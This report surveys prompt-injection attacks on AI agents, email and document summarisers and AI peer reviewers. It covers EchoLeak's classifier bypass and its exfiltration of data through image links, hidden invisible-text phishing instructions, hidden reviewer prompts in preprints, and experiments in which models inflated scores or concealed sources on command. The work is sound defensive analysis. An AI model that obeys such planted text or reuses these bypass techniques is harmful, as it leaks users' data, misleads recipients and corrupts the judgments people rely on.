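Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an assessment that the weapons text threatens only "naive LLM-first triage systems". The text does not affect tools that match known patterns, parse the code or monitor it as it runs, because these do not depend on a model's opinion. Several companies found and analysed these packages, so the text did not hide them from everyone, but the reports would not include a package that slipped past every scanner.

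### Install instructions without an attacker

Agents can also pick up a dangerous instruction that nobody planted. One example is react-codeshift, the invented package name that spread through AI-written skills. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that some of the repositories mentioning it explicitly tell agents to install it.

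TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, concerns a similar gap. On 120 domains, researchers found unclaimed references in llms.txt files, which guide AI models around a website. According to the headline, agents installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. According to the summary beneath it, criminals could exploit the references and agents could install malware as a result. An installation inside a company's network would be serious, but it would not by itself be evidence of an attack.

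### The cases side by side

The table lists Miasma twice because its hooks and its Cursor rules need different grades.

| Case and date | Entry point | What the agent did | Documented harm | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Prompt added to the extension's own code | Nothing, because the code failed to run | None, according to Amazon | Confirmed tampering, no indirect injection |
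| Nx, August 2025 | Malicious npm packages | Malware started it and told it to look for private files | Stolen credentials published on GitHub | Confirmed malware attack that used agents as tools |
| Cline, January to February 2026 | Title of a GitHub issue | Probably installed the attacker's package | Unauthorised release, downloaded about 4,000 times | Confirmed attack, with the injection inferred |
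| Miasma's hooks, June 2026 | Settings files added with stolen accounts | Its software ran a command when a session began | Stolen credentials, with no count for agents | Confirmed malware attack, no injection |
| Miasma's Cursor rules, June 2026 | Text added with stolen accounts | No report that any agent obeyed | None traced to the text | Planted in the wild |
| CodingEagles, June 2026 | Malicious npm package | Spread the code, according to the victim | Infected files in more than eight projects | Victim's report of malware, injection unproven |
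| Hades, June 2026 | Text in malicious Python packages | One model stopped responding in an informal test | No scanner known to have approved a package | Planted in the wild |

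## How does text that no reader can see change a summary?

The sender of a PDF or an email can format a passage so that it never appears on the screen, but the software that passes the text to a summariser still includes it. The model then works from text that the reader can't see. A developer who grew suspicious of a README or an issue title could open it and read the planted text, but someone who opens a PDF or an email like this may see nothing wrong.

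### How a PDF stores its words

A PDF is like a list of drawing instructions. For each piece of text, the file specifies the characters, font, size, colour and position. A viewing program follows these instructions to display the page. A text extractor reads the same instructions but keeps only the characters, and perhaps their positions so that it can put lines and columns in order. It usually ignores colour, which rarely matters for searching a document or copying from it.

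An author can hide words from readers while leaving them in the file. White text is invisible on a white background, and text one point high looks like a faint line. Text can also sit beyond the edge of the page or underneath a picture. The PDF format even has a setting that places text on the page without displaying it, which scanning software uses to make scanned documents searchable. A scan is only an image, so the software recognises the words and places them invisibly over it. A program that discarded all invisible text would lose the contents of many scanned documents.

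Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether court software sometimes takes in a different document from the one the judge reads. Schlegel also described files in which a black bar seems to cover protected information, but a search still returns the hidden words. The bar and the words are separate drawing instructions, so adding the bar does not remove the words.

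### Reading the text, the picture or both

A summariser can turn each page into a picture and read that instead of the stored text. White letters on a white background are then invisible to the model too. But reading pictures takes more computing than extracting text, and it can garble small type or long numbers. It also picks up words that extraction misses, such as the instructions in a picture that led agents to leak passwords in the Ghostcommit tests. Software may also be able to read grey letters too pale for a person to notice.

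Extracting the stored text and also running text recognition on a picture of the page helps if the software compares the results. A full sentence in the stored text where the page looks blank is a good reason to stop and inspect the file. Smaller differences are normal, because text recognition makes mistakes and many files contain image descriptions for blind readers. If the software gives the model both the picture and the extracted text without comparing them, the model still receives the hidden passage.

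| Where the words are | Text extraction | Page read as a picture | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or minute letters | Finds them | Misses them | Shows a mismatch |
| Beyond the edge of the page | Usually finds them | Misses them | Shows a mismatch if extraction found them |
| Very pale grey letters | Finds them | May read them | Shows a mismatch only if the picture reader missed them |
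| Inside a picture | Misses them | Reads them | Shows a mismatch, as for any photo with words in it |

Emails raise the same problem. Most use HTML, the language of web pages, which combines words with instructions for formatting them. LineaEDP's *Phishing* lists three methods of hiding text that the email security company Barracuda found in use: shrinking the visible area around the text, positioning the text off the screen, and setting the type size to zero. Software that keeps the words but strips out the formatting removes the only sign that a passage was invisible. A model that receives the raw HTML could in principle detect the zero type size, but it also receives comments, which are notes in the code that mail programs never display.

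Removing all of a document's formatting leaves invisible characters in place, because they are part of the text. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* explains that Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has a largely disused block that copies the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Many programs display nothing for these characters, but a model that receives them can decode them as text.

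Any stretch of text in a Word file can be formatted as white or "Hidden". The file can also contain comments and text that was deleted while Word was tracking changes. Extraction programs differ in which of these they return, so the same file may be harmless in one summariser but not in another.

### A sixth question on a five-question quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested how two assistants would handle an invisible addition that was neither a threat nor a trick. He made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. He added a sixth problem (solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0) to the stored text of the second version, along with requests for any AI solver to identify its maker and version and provide a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*.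 He also reversed two of the visible questions in the stored text.

Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the five questions and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. In the altered one, they also solved the sixth problem, correctly finding that t is 3 or 8, but ignored the other additions and kept the visible questions in their printed order.

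Both assistants also told the user that the sixth problem was in the file but not on the visible page. Claude said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as part of the document and not as instructions. That rule didn't stop it from solving the sixth problem, which was not addressed to an AI and looked like any other question on the quiz. The assistants seem to have rejected text that sounded like an attack but accepted this problem because it sounded like the rest of the document.

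That interpretation is based on four answer sheets, one for each assistant and version. Howard acknowledges that he can't calculate a failure rate from them, and he didn't control how either product processed the PDF.

Whether the assistants did anything wrong is also debatable. The user asked for complete answers to the attached quiz, and a formatting accident could have hidden a real question. If an assistant answers the hidden question and says where it was, the user can delete the answer. Howard objects that the user had authorised work on a five-question quiz, and that text in the file enlarged the task.

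His objection carries more weight when the extra work costs money. Suppose an office asks an assistant to pay every item on a supplier's invoice, which has five visible items and a hidden sixth. An assistant that behaves as Claude and Codex did would pay all six and mention the oddity afterwards. The sixth item would not need to contain a command or mention AI, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would have little to detect.

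### A false security warning from Gemini

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini model writes for Gmail users. An unnamed researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, a Mozilla team. 0DIN later staged an error message that led Claude Code to run an attacker's command.

The researcher wrote an email with a passage in invisible type, worded as an administrator's order for Gemini to end its summary with a particular warning. When the recipient opened the email and clicked the summary button, Gemini added the warning, a false notice that the user's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. In a real attack, the attacker would answer the call.

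The email needed no link or attachment, the things many mail filters examine first. Many people have learned to distrust a stranger's email about a stolen password, but in Gemini's summary the same warning looks as though it comes from Google. The victim still had to make the call and give something away, and 0DIN rated the attack's likely impact as moderate.

This was a demonstration, and Figueroa doesn't report how many attempts the researcher made or which version of Gemini wrote the summaries. He says the method still worked after Google published mitigations in response to similar reports in 2024. According to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini’s summary feature* (2025), Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using this attack in the wild and was strengthening its defences, but it didn't describe a specific fix.

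### EchoLeak and the summary that sends data out

The false warning appeared only on the recipient's screen, and the attacker learned nothing unless the recipient phoned. If the summariser has the whole lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out), the attacker can receive data without persuading anyone.

EchoLeak used one email to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Only a company's own employees can use Copilot. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mail, files and chats and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, got a stranger's email into that context and extracted internal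 data from it.

The researchers needed Copilot to retrieve their email. Microsoft has not published how the search works, so they assumed a common design, which represents each passage as a point in a mathematical space and places passages with similar meanings close together. The search represents a question as a point too, and returns the passages nearest to it. A short email occupies one point and is near few questions, so the researchers wrote a very long one that the search would split into many passages. They presented each part as a guide to a common office subject, such as starting a new job or taking leave, and repeated their instructions under every heading. Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various topics.

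Microsoft had a classifier to keep planted instructions away from the model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as requests to the employee who received the email, without mentioning Copilot or AI. As with Howard's sixth problem, the wording disguised the instructions. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the instructions hidden, but Ravia doesn't describe them as invisible. They could have been ordinary black text, because the attack did not need the employee to open the email.

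The instructions led the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image, which is also how Noma later got data out of Salesforce. Copilot normally deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. Microsoft, like Salesforce, let its page load images only from approved sites. The researchers got around this with an address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that would fetch any page it was given, so the data left through Microsoft's own server.

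The email also instructed its supposed recipient never to mention it, for compliance reasons. Copilot therefore didn't list the email as a source, and the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application. The employee didn't have to click a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. The attack differs less from earlier ones than Ravia's claim suggests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, using invisible characters. The user had to click that link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

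EchoLeak was a demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title. Aim Labs wrote the email and ran the test on a real product. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft was better placed to check than most companies, since stolen data would have passed through its Teams server, but these accounts don't explain how it checked.

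Severity scores for the flaw also differ, with Microsoft giving it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database giving it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Aim Labs reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, a month before the public announcement. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the unusual links and embedded images from outside messages, and that Microsoft reportedly added an option to limit Copilot's use of such messages. The new option may explain why two of Aim's pages disagree. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says companies can configure Copilot not to use external emails. That setting would have stopped EchoLeak, but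 it also prevents Copilot from answering questions about anything a customer or supplier has written.

A year later Microsoft recorded another Copilot flaw that could disclose information to an outsider. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists command injection as the cause, but the description is too brief to show whether the attack used planted text.

### Invisible text with a way out

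An attack called ShadowLeak combined invisible text with data theft, whereas EchoLeak relied on disguise. ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. The researchers sent an email with visually hidden instructions for Deep Research to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that included that information. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests, but doesn't give the number of tests.

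In EchoLeak, the victim's browser sent the request that leaked the data. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research sent it from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it.

*The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes a third way a summary can do damage. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent, an AI assistant in the legal research service vLex. The researchers hid text disguised as a witness quotation in a document. When they asked Vincent to list the document's direct quotations, it included the planted one, which contained an attacker's web address. The vLex page displayed Vincent's answer as web content, so a false vLex login screen appeared over the chat. Anything a user typed there would have gone to the attacker.

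The researchers had asked for quotations and the planted text looked like one, so Vincent did roughly what they asked. The more serious mistake was in the page that displayed the answer. If it had shown the answer as plain text, the reader would have seen only an odd quotation. PromptArmor also described a way to steal data without a click. This case, too, was a demonstration, and vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

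### Phishing emails for two readers

Criminals have started to put hidden instructions into real phishing emails, according to research Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like a company's internal correspondence. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge a sender's reputation. Its attachment was locked with a password given in the message, so that the recipient could open it but security software could not easily inspect it.

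The invisible text was meant for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary and so prompt the recipient to open it. Without the hidden text, a good assistant might have pointed out that the message looked suspicious.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden request for the assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could then send money to the attacker. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack would not need access to private files or a way to send data out.

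The emails are real cases of planted instructions. Mascellino doesn't report that any assistant obeyed them or that any company lost money, and he notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. He also names no assistant, so no vendor's response is on record. A year earlier, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) made a similar claim, that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside benign-looking emails. Barracuda sells email security and has a commercial interest in the threat, but it also sees a great deal of criminal email that outsiders don't.

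Hidden text in an email is usually not an instruction to an assistant. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda detected more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless invisible text. The padding dilutes the suspicious words, making filters more likely to let the email through. Some of these filters use language models, but the padding contains no instructions for them.

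The security company Sublime Security found phishing emails that contained an Adidas newsletter or a whole romance novel in type too small to see. Luke Wescott, who works on threat detection there, said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* that his team found a few dozen distinct cases in a week. He thought the method could fool an AI filter, but said his team "did not see it work."

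Microsoft wrote a rule to detect invisible Unicode characters in emails because attackers can use them to smuggle instructions to a model. ITPro reports that alerts rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for three months. When Microsoft's researchers examined a sample of the flagged emails, they found no hidden instructions. The senders had put invisible characters in the middle of financial words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would miss them. This campaign accounted for about 96 percent of the flagged volume. A count of emails with hidden text would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of attempts to manipulate an assistant.

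### White text in court

Lawyers and litigants have also hidden white text in court filings to influence AI systems, as some researchers have done in papers to influence AI reviewers. In Brazil, two lawyers added an invisible passage to a petition in a labour court in Parauapebas. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes it as an instruction for the court's AI to review the petition without challenging it, regardless of any other instructions.

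Brazilian labour courts use an AI system called Galileu. Lee and Wood report that Galileu flagged the passage before the model processed it. In May 2026 the court fined the lawyers 10 percent of the sum in dispute, about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar. The passage was planted in a real case but had no effect on it. It is stronger evidence of intent than most planted text, because the lawyers wrote it for a particular court and case, and their client stood to gain.

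Matthew Elliott tried something similar in Connecticut two months later. He was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, and on 24 July he filed a motion with hidden text instructing any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. The text was white and set in three- or four-point type, depending on the account. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed the extra white space it left. Lee and Wood add that the judge, Walter Spader, spotted the text on a printout.

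Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings and that the hidden text in Elliott's motion had affected no ruling, but he still punished the attempt. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) recounts that he compared the text to a secret communication with the court that the other side could not see or answer. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule requiring people to check what an AI tool writes for them. The rule didn't cover text meant to mislead somebody else's tool, so he relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings.

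Elliott said he was auditing the court to find out whether software was reading his filings. He told 404 Media that the hidden text would either go undiscovered or confirm that an AI had processed the document. But an audit would not have required the model to agree with him. He could have hidden a harmless request, as Howard did with his sixth problem, and looked for a response to it. Spader did not believe him, partly because Elliott kept hiding text after the court had called a hearing about it. The later messages were jokes, including a link to a SpongeBob video.

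404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters then asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This result is only weak evidence that the hidden text had no influence, because the reporters don't describe testing the same motion without it. ChatGPT might have given the same ruling or a harsher one. It also claimed to have noticed the text only after the reporters asked about a prompt injection.

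On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but allowed the lawsuit to continue. Elliott must now file on paper, which removes white text because a printer leaves it blank. He objected that light grey text could survive on paper and enter the court's system again when a clerk scanned it. Text recognition might turn the pale letters back into ordinary characters, and the scanned file would have no record that they had been hard to see.

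## What happened when authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers?

Researchers were hiding white text in scientific papers a year before Matthew Elliott hid it in his motion. On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints on the site arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. A *preprint* is a paper shared publicly before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea.

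In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few experts to judge each submission and relies heavily on their reports and scores to decide what to publish. Submissions have grown very quickly in machine learning. ICML, one of the field's largest conferences, received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). To cope, some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes, often against the rules. The hidden instructions target that chatbot, so the reviewer is the user and the author is the outsider.

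Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases a week after the news broke and found 18 preprints with hidden instructions, which he sorted into four types. Ten papers contained instructions to write a positive review and, in some cases, to leave out any negatives. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, along with reasons for doing so. Two combined these instructions. The last three contained an outline for the whole review, listing strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. A review written to that outline would probably arouse less suspicion than pure praise, because it would contain some criticism.

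Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or among published papers. He could find only wording he had thought to search for, so 18 is a minimum.

A blog post, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea of hiding instructions to AI reviewers to a tweet by the Nvidia researcher Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper that Rui Ye and colleagues posted about two weeks later. The post says that Lorraine and Ye's group wanted to expose the weakness of AI review, not to cheat. TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review* describes Lorraine's tweet differently, as a suggestion that authors could use hidden prompts to avoid bad reviews from AI.

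### A trap that praises its author

According to Lin, one author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, and a university promised new guidelines on AI. Another author defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, which would make it a trap for people breaking the rules. Elliott gave a similar defense when he said he was auditing the court.

A hidden instruction can expose a reviewer's use of AI only if the author can recognise its effect in the review. If an author hides an instruction to mention an unrelated theorem, and a review mentions it, that is good evidence that the reviewer used AI. An instruction to praise the paper doesn't provide such evidence, because a human could just as well have written the favourable review it produces. The author also has no reason to complain about a favourable review.

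Lin rejects the defence for a similar reason. He argues that a genuine trap would use a neutral or self-defeating instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas all the authors he found had chosen instructions that helped them. He also objects that the defence lets authors decide afterwards what they were doing, since they may get a good review if nobody notices the text and can call it a test if somebody does.

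The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) asked an author who had hidden a prompt about using a neutral instruction, one that didn't ask for praise. The author admitted not having considered this at the time, and said that in hindsight it would have been the better choice because it might not have risked rejection. But the author also worried that a reviewer who received something obviously odd, such as a risotto recipe, would notice the trick and work around it. That is a good reason to use a subtle marker, such as a made-up citation, but not a reason to ask for praise. The author may still have sincerely resented AI reviewers, since someone can be angry about lazy reviewing and also want to benefit from it.

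### Did the instructions work?

No public evidence ties the acceptance of any of these papers to its hidden text, so the preprints count only as real-world attempts. Lin argues that the attempt is misconduct even if it fails. He cites a study in which hidden text worked 98.6 percent of the time, but that study was about detecting AI-written reviews, not changing a verdict. He also reports a more relevant result from Rui Ye and colleagues, whose hidden text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own brief test, the prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

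Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, imitated a lazy reviewer as closely as they could. They asked researchers what prompt they would use to get a review from a chatbot and received four, from 130 words to more than a thousand. They took 26 papers that ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, had rejected, and added a hidden line to the first page of each in tiny white type. Then they uploaded the PDFs to ChatGPT by hand, running each combination of paper, hidden line and prompt ten times.

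GPT-4o gave the unaltered papers, all of which ICLR had rejected, an average of 7.93 out of 10. The average rose to 9.79 when the papers contained a hidden line worded as the reviewer's own wish to see the paper accepted. In smaller tests on two papers, the same approach raised the average from 6.40 to 9.39 with OpenAI's o3, but only from 7.23 to 7.78 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A different wording raised Gemini's average to 8.19. Because of upload limits, the researchers could try only one attack on Claude Sonnet 4, a passage that posed as a user in distress to stop it from reviewing the paper. Claude abandoned the review every time.

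The researchers began each hidden line with an imitation of the marker that chat software uses to label a user's turn. One of their hidden requests worked on GPT-4o in at least 90 percent of trials with the marker and in 5 percent or fewer without it. This fits the finding of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models tend to treat text as the user's if it looks like something the user wrote.

The real preprints used no such markers. When Collu and colleagues put five of the prompts from Lin's list into two papers and gave the papers to GPT-4o, the scores did not measurably change. They conclude that the prompts "did not meaningfully affect the peer-review process", but the test can't establish that because it used papers other than the original preprints and only one model, which already rated both papers at about 8 without the prompts.

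Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that a prompt very similar to the most common one on Lin's list can work well on other models. They tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, a third large conference. They hid the instruction by altering a font so that readers would see a copyright notice, while software extracting the text would still get the instruction. A search for white or tiny letters would not find it.

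The table shows results for five of the models on papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 before the researchers added the instruction.

| Model and release date | Score rose, NeurIPS 2022 papers | Score rose, ICLR 2025 papers | Reached 8 or more, NeurIPS 2022 | Reached 8 or more, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 96.4% | 25.8% | 94.1% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
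| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 74.2% | 74.3% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 78.6% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 63.4% |

The newest model in the table is among the easiest to manipulate, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. The maker seems to matter more, although Li and colleagues tested only small models from Google and Anthropic. Some of the small increases for GPT-5.4 and Claude may be ordinary variation between runs, since the measure counts every rise and ignores every fall. The papers being reviewed also make a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the same instruction worked almost every time on one conference's papers and about a quarter of the time on another's.

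The position of the instruction also mattered. On Gemini 3 Flash, it worked best at the end of the paper, where it raised 91 percent of the low scores. But text there doesn't always reach the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested white text in the conclusions of rejected papers on several specialised reviewing systems. One system usually cut papers off before the conclusion, so the researchers had to add the text to its input.

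### Fifteen attacks on thirteen models

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues adapted 15 known jailbreaking methods to peer review in *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), instead of using the blunt orders found in the preprints. Some methods disguised the instruction with symbols or misspellings, some presented it as a technical test of the reviewing software, and others invented endorsements from experts. The researchers tested the methods on eight open models, run on their own computers, and five commercial ones. Each model scored a paper from 0 to 35, and a total above 20 counted as some form of acceptance.

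Several open models were very easy to manipulate. The most effective attacks raised the average score Mistral Small gave by almost 14 points, enough to turn a clear rejection into an acceptance, and increased its acceptance rate by as much as 86 percentage points. Gemma 3 was nearly as easy to manipulate. Most of the attacks had little effect on Qwen 3, which is about the same size as Gemma 3, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

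Of the 200 documents, 125 were papers that ICLR had rejected, 45 were papers it had accepted, and 30 were blank conference templates with no research in them. The 86 percent figure is therefore not the share of bad papers that got through. The templates are a useful check, because a model that accepts one clearly hasn't judged the science, but they make the overall figure harder to apply to real submissions.

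The commercial models resisted the attacks much better on a subset of 50 documents. None of the 15 attacks increased the number of papers that GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini accepted, and no attack gained more than one acceptance from Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, and one attack raised its acceptance rate by 13 percentage points, or about six papers. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that its skill at reasoning made it more vulnerable to instructions disguised as a logic puzzle. Six papers are weak evidence for that theory, and GPT-5 also reasons well. Invented endorsements often backfired. A claim of unanimous support at a workshop lowered GPT-5's score for a paper by about one point.

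It is unclear whether the experiment tested the method of hiding the instructions as well as their wording. The researchers describe putting white, one-point type in a corner of the last page before converting the PDF to text with a program called MinerU. But according to the caption of their diagram, they added the attack after the conversion. If the caption is right, the results show how models respond to the instructions but not whether the hidden text would have survived the conversion.

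### How ICML caught reviewers with hidden text

In 2026, ICML's organisers themselves hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Reviewers worked under either a conservative policy, which banned LLMs, or a permissive one, which allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging the work. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative one.

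*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added a hidden instruction to the PDF telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review form, the phrases revealed that an LLM had been used. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

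Requiring two random phrases keeps false accusations rare. Suppose an honest review happens to contain seven phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among the seven is about (7/170,000)², or less than two in a billion. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were like this, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000, which is the error rate Kim and colleagues give for the scheme. This protection comes from the random draw, so the organisers don't have to guess from a reviewer's style whether a machine wrote the text. A person also checked every match, because an honest reviewer might have found the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review.

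The organisers found and deleted 795 reviews containing the phrases, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. If one of these *reciprocal reviewers* broke the ban, ICML rejected the paper that person was responsible for. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2 percent of all submissions.

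Agarwal and colleagues describe all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, but Kim and colleagues count only 398 reciprocal reviewers behind the 497 rejections. The 506 probably include people who had no paper that could be rejected.

The trap caught only a small part of the AI use. In an anonymous survey in July 2026, after reviewing ended, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and the survey excluded those ICML had caught. The two figures measure different things, because a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review alone won't reproduce any hidden phrase. The organisers acknowledge that their method was easy to defeat, especially since it was public for almost the entire review period. Hundreds of people were still caught, which suggests they had not looked closely at what they submitted.

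ICML ran the same test on about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, without punishing anyone, and found the phrases in 2.9 percent of them. Across both policies, hidden text affected nearly 1,800 real reviews. This is much stronger evidence of an effect on real users than anything known about the 18 preprints, although the text came from the conference and not from an attacker. An author's hidden instruction to praise the paper could have reached the same chatbots the same way, but the experiments show that whether it would have raised the scores depends on the model.

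### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS adopted a similar method for its 2026 conference, and some of its reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he sometimes converts papers to Word documents, and that doing so revealed hidden instructions in one he was reviewing. He assumed the authors had planted them and rejected the paper, but reversed his decision after he found hidden instructions in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online.

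Auer's mistake shows a drawback of the method. Since the preprint scandal, a reviewer who finds hidden text has good reason to suspect the authors, and may punish them for something the conference did. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who report the text not to hold it against the paper, but this doesn't help if a reviewer marks the paper down without saying why. Telling all reviewers about the hidden text would prevent such mistakes, but it would also warn the people the trap is meant to catch. ICML's experience suggests that such a warning may weaken the trap only modestly.

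Auer also objects on principle, writing that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on." Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Both may be describing their colleagues accurately, but neither offers a survey. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address peer review's larger problems, and thinks reviewers get too much of the blame.

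The NeurIPS version may also be less reliable than ICML's. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as an example of NeurIPS's telltale phrases, which an honest reviewer could easily write. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used a few ordinary phrases for every paper, ICML's calculation of the error rate wouldn't apply. NeurIPS won't discuss the details, so outsiders can't tell what other checks it makes before it accuses anyone.

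ICML's penalty also raises a question of fairness, because rejecting a paper hurts co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. ICML did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad. In a randomised trial at the same conference, Kim and colleagues found similar acceptance rates under both policies, 27.0 percent under the ban and 26.5 percent under the permissive policy. The case for the penalty therefore rests on the broken promise, not on demonstrated harm to the papers.

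### Who may hide an instruction?

When the preprints came to light, the publishers' rules that Lin reviewed covered reviewers' use of AI but not hidden text from authors. Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Of the 100 leading medical journals in a study that Lin cites, 46 prohibited reviewers from using AI, 32 permitted some uses and 22 gave no guidance.

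Some conferences have since adopted rules on hidden text. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct. According to the Blog of the APA, ICML accepts hidden prompts if they are "intended to detect if LLMs are being used by reviewers". Under that rule, an author could hide a request for a made-up citation but would have trouble justifying a request for praise.

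Lin wants journals to screen submissions automatically for hidden instructions. A search for known phrases would have caught the 18 preprints, but Collu and colleagues got around such searches by splitting words or replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. Their disguised request still worked in 79 percent of trials on GPT-4o, compared with 93 percent for the original.

### The same trick in a CV

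Job applicants can hide text in a CV just as authors can in a paper. David C gives the example of a sentence telling the screening software to approve the candidate. The experiments on papers suggest that such a sentence might raise the score on some models and have no effect on others, but they don't show whether it has ever got anyone a job.

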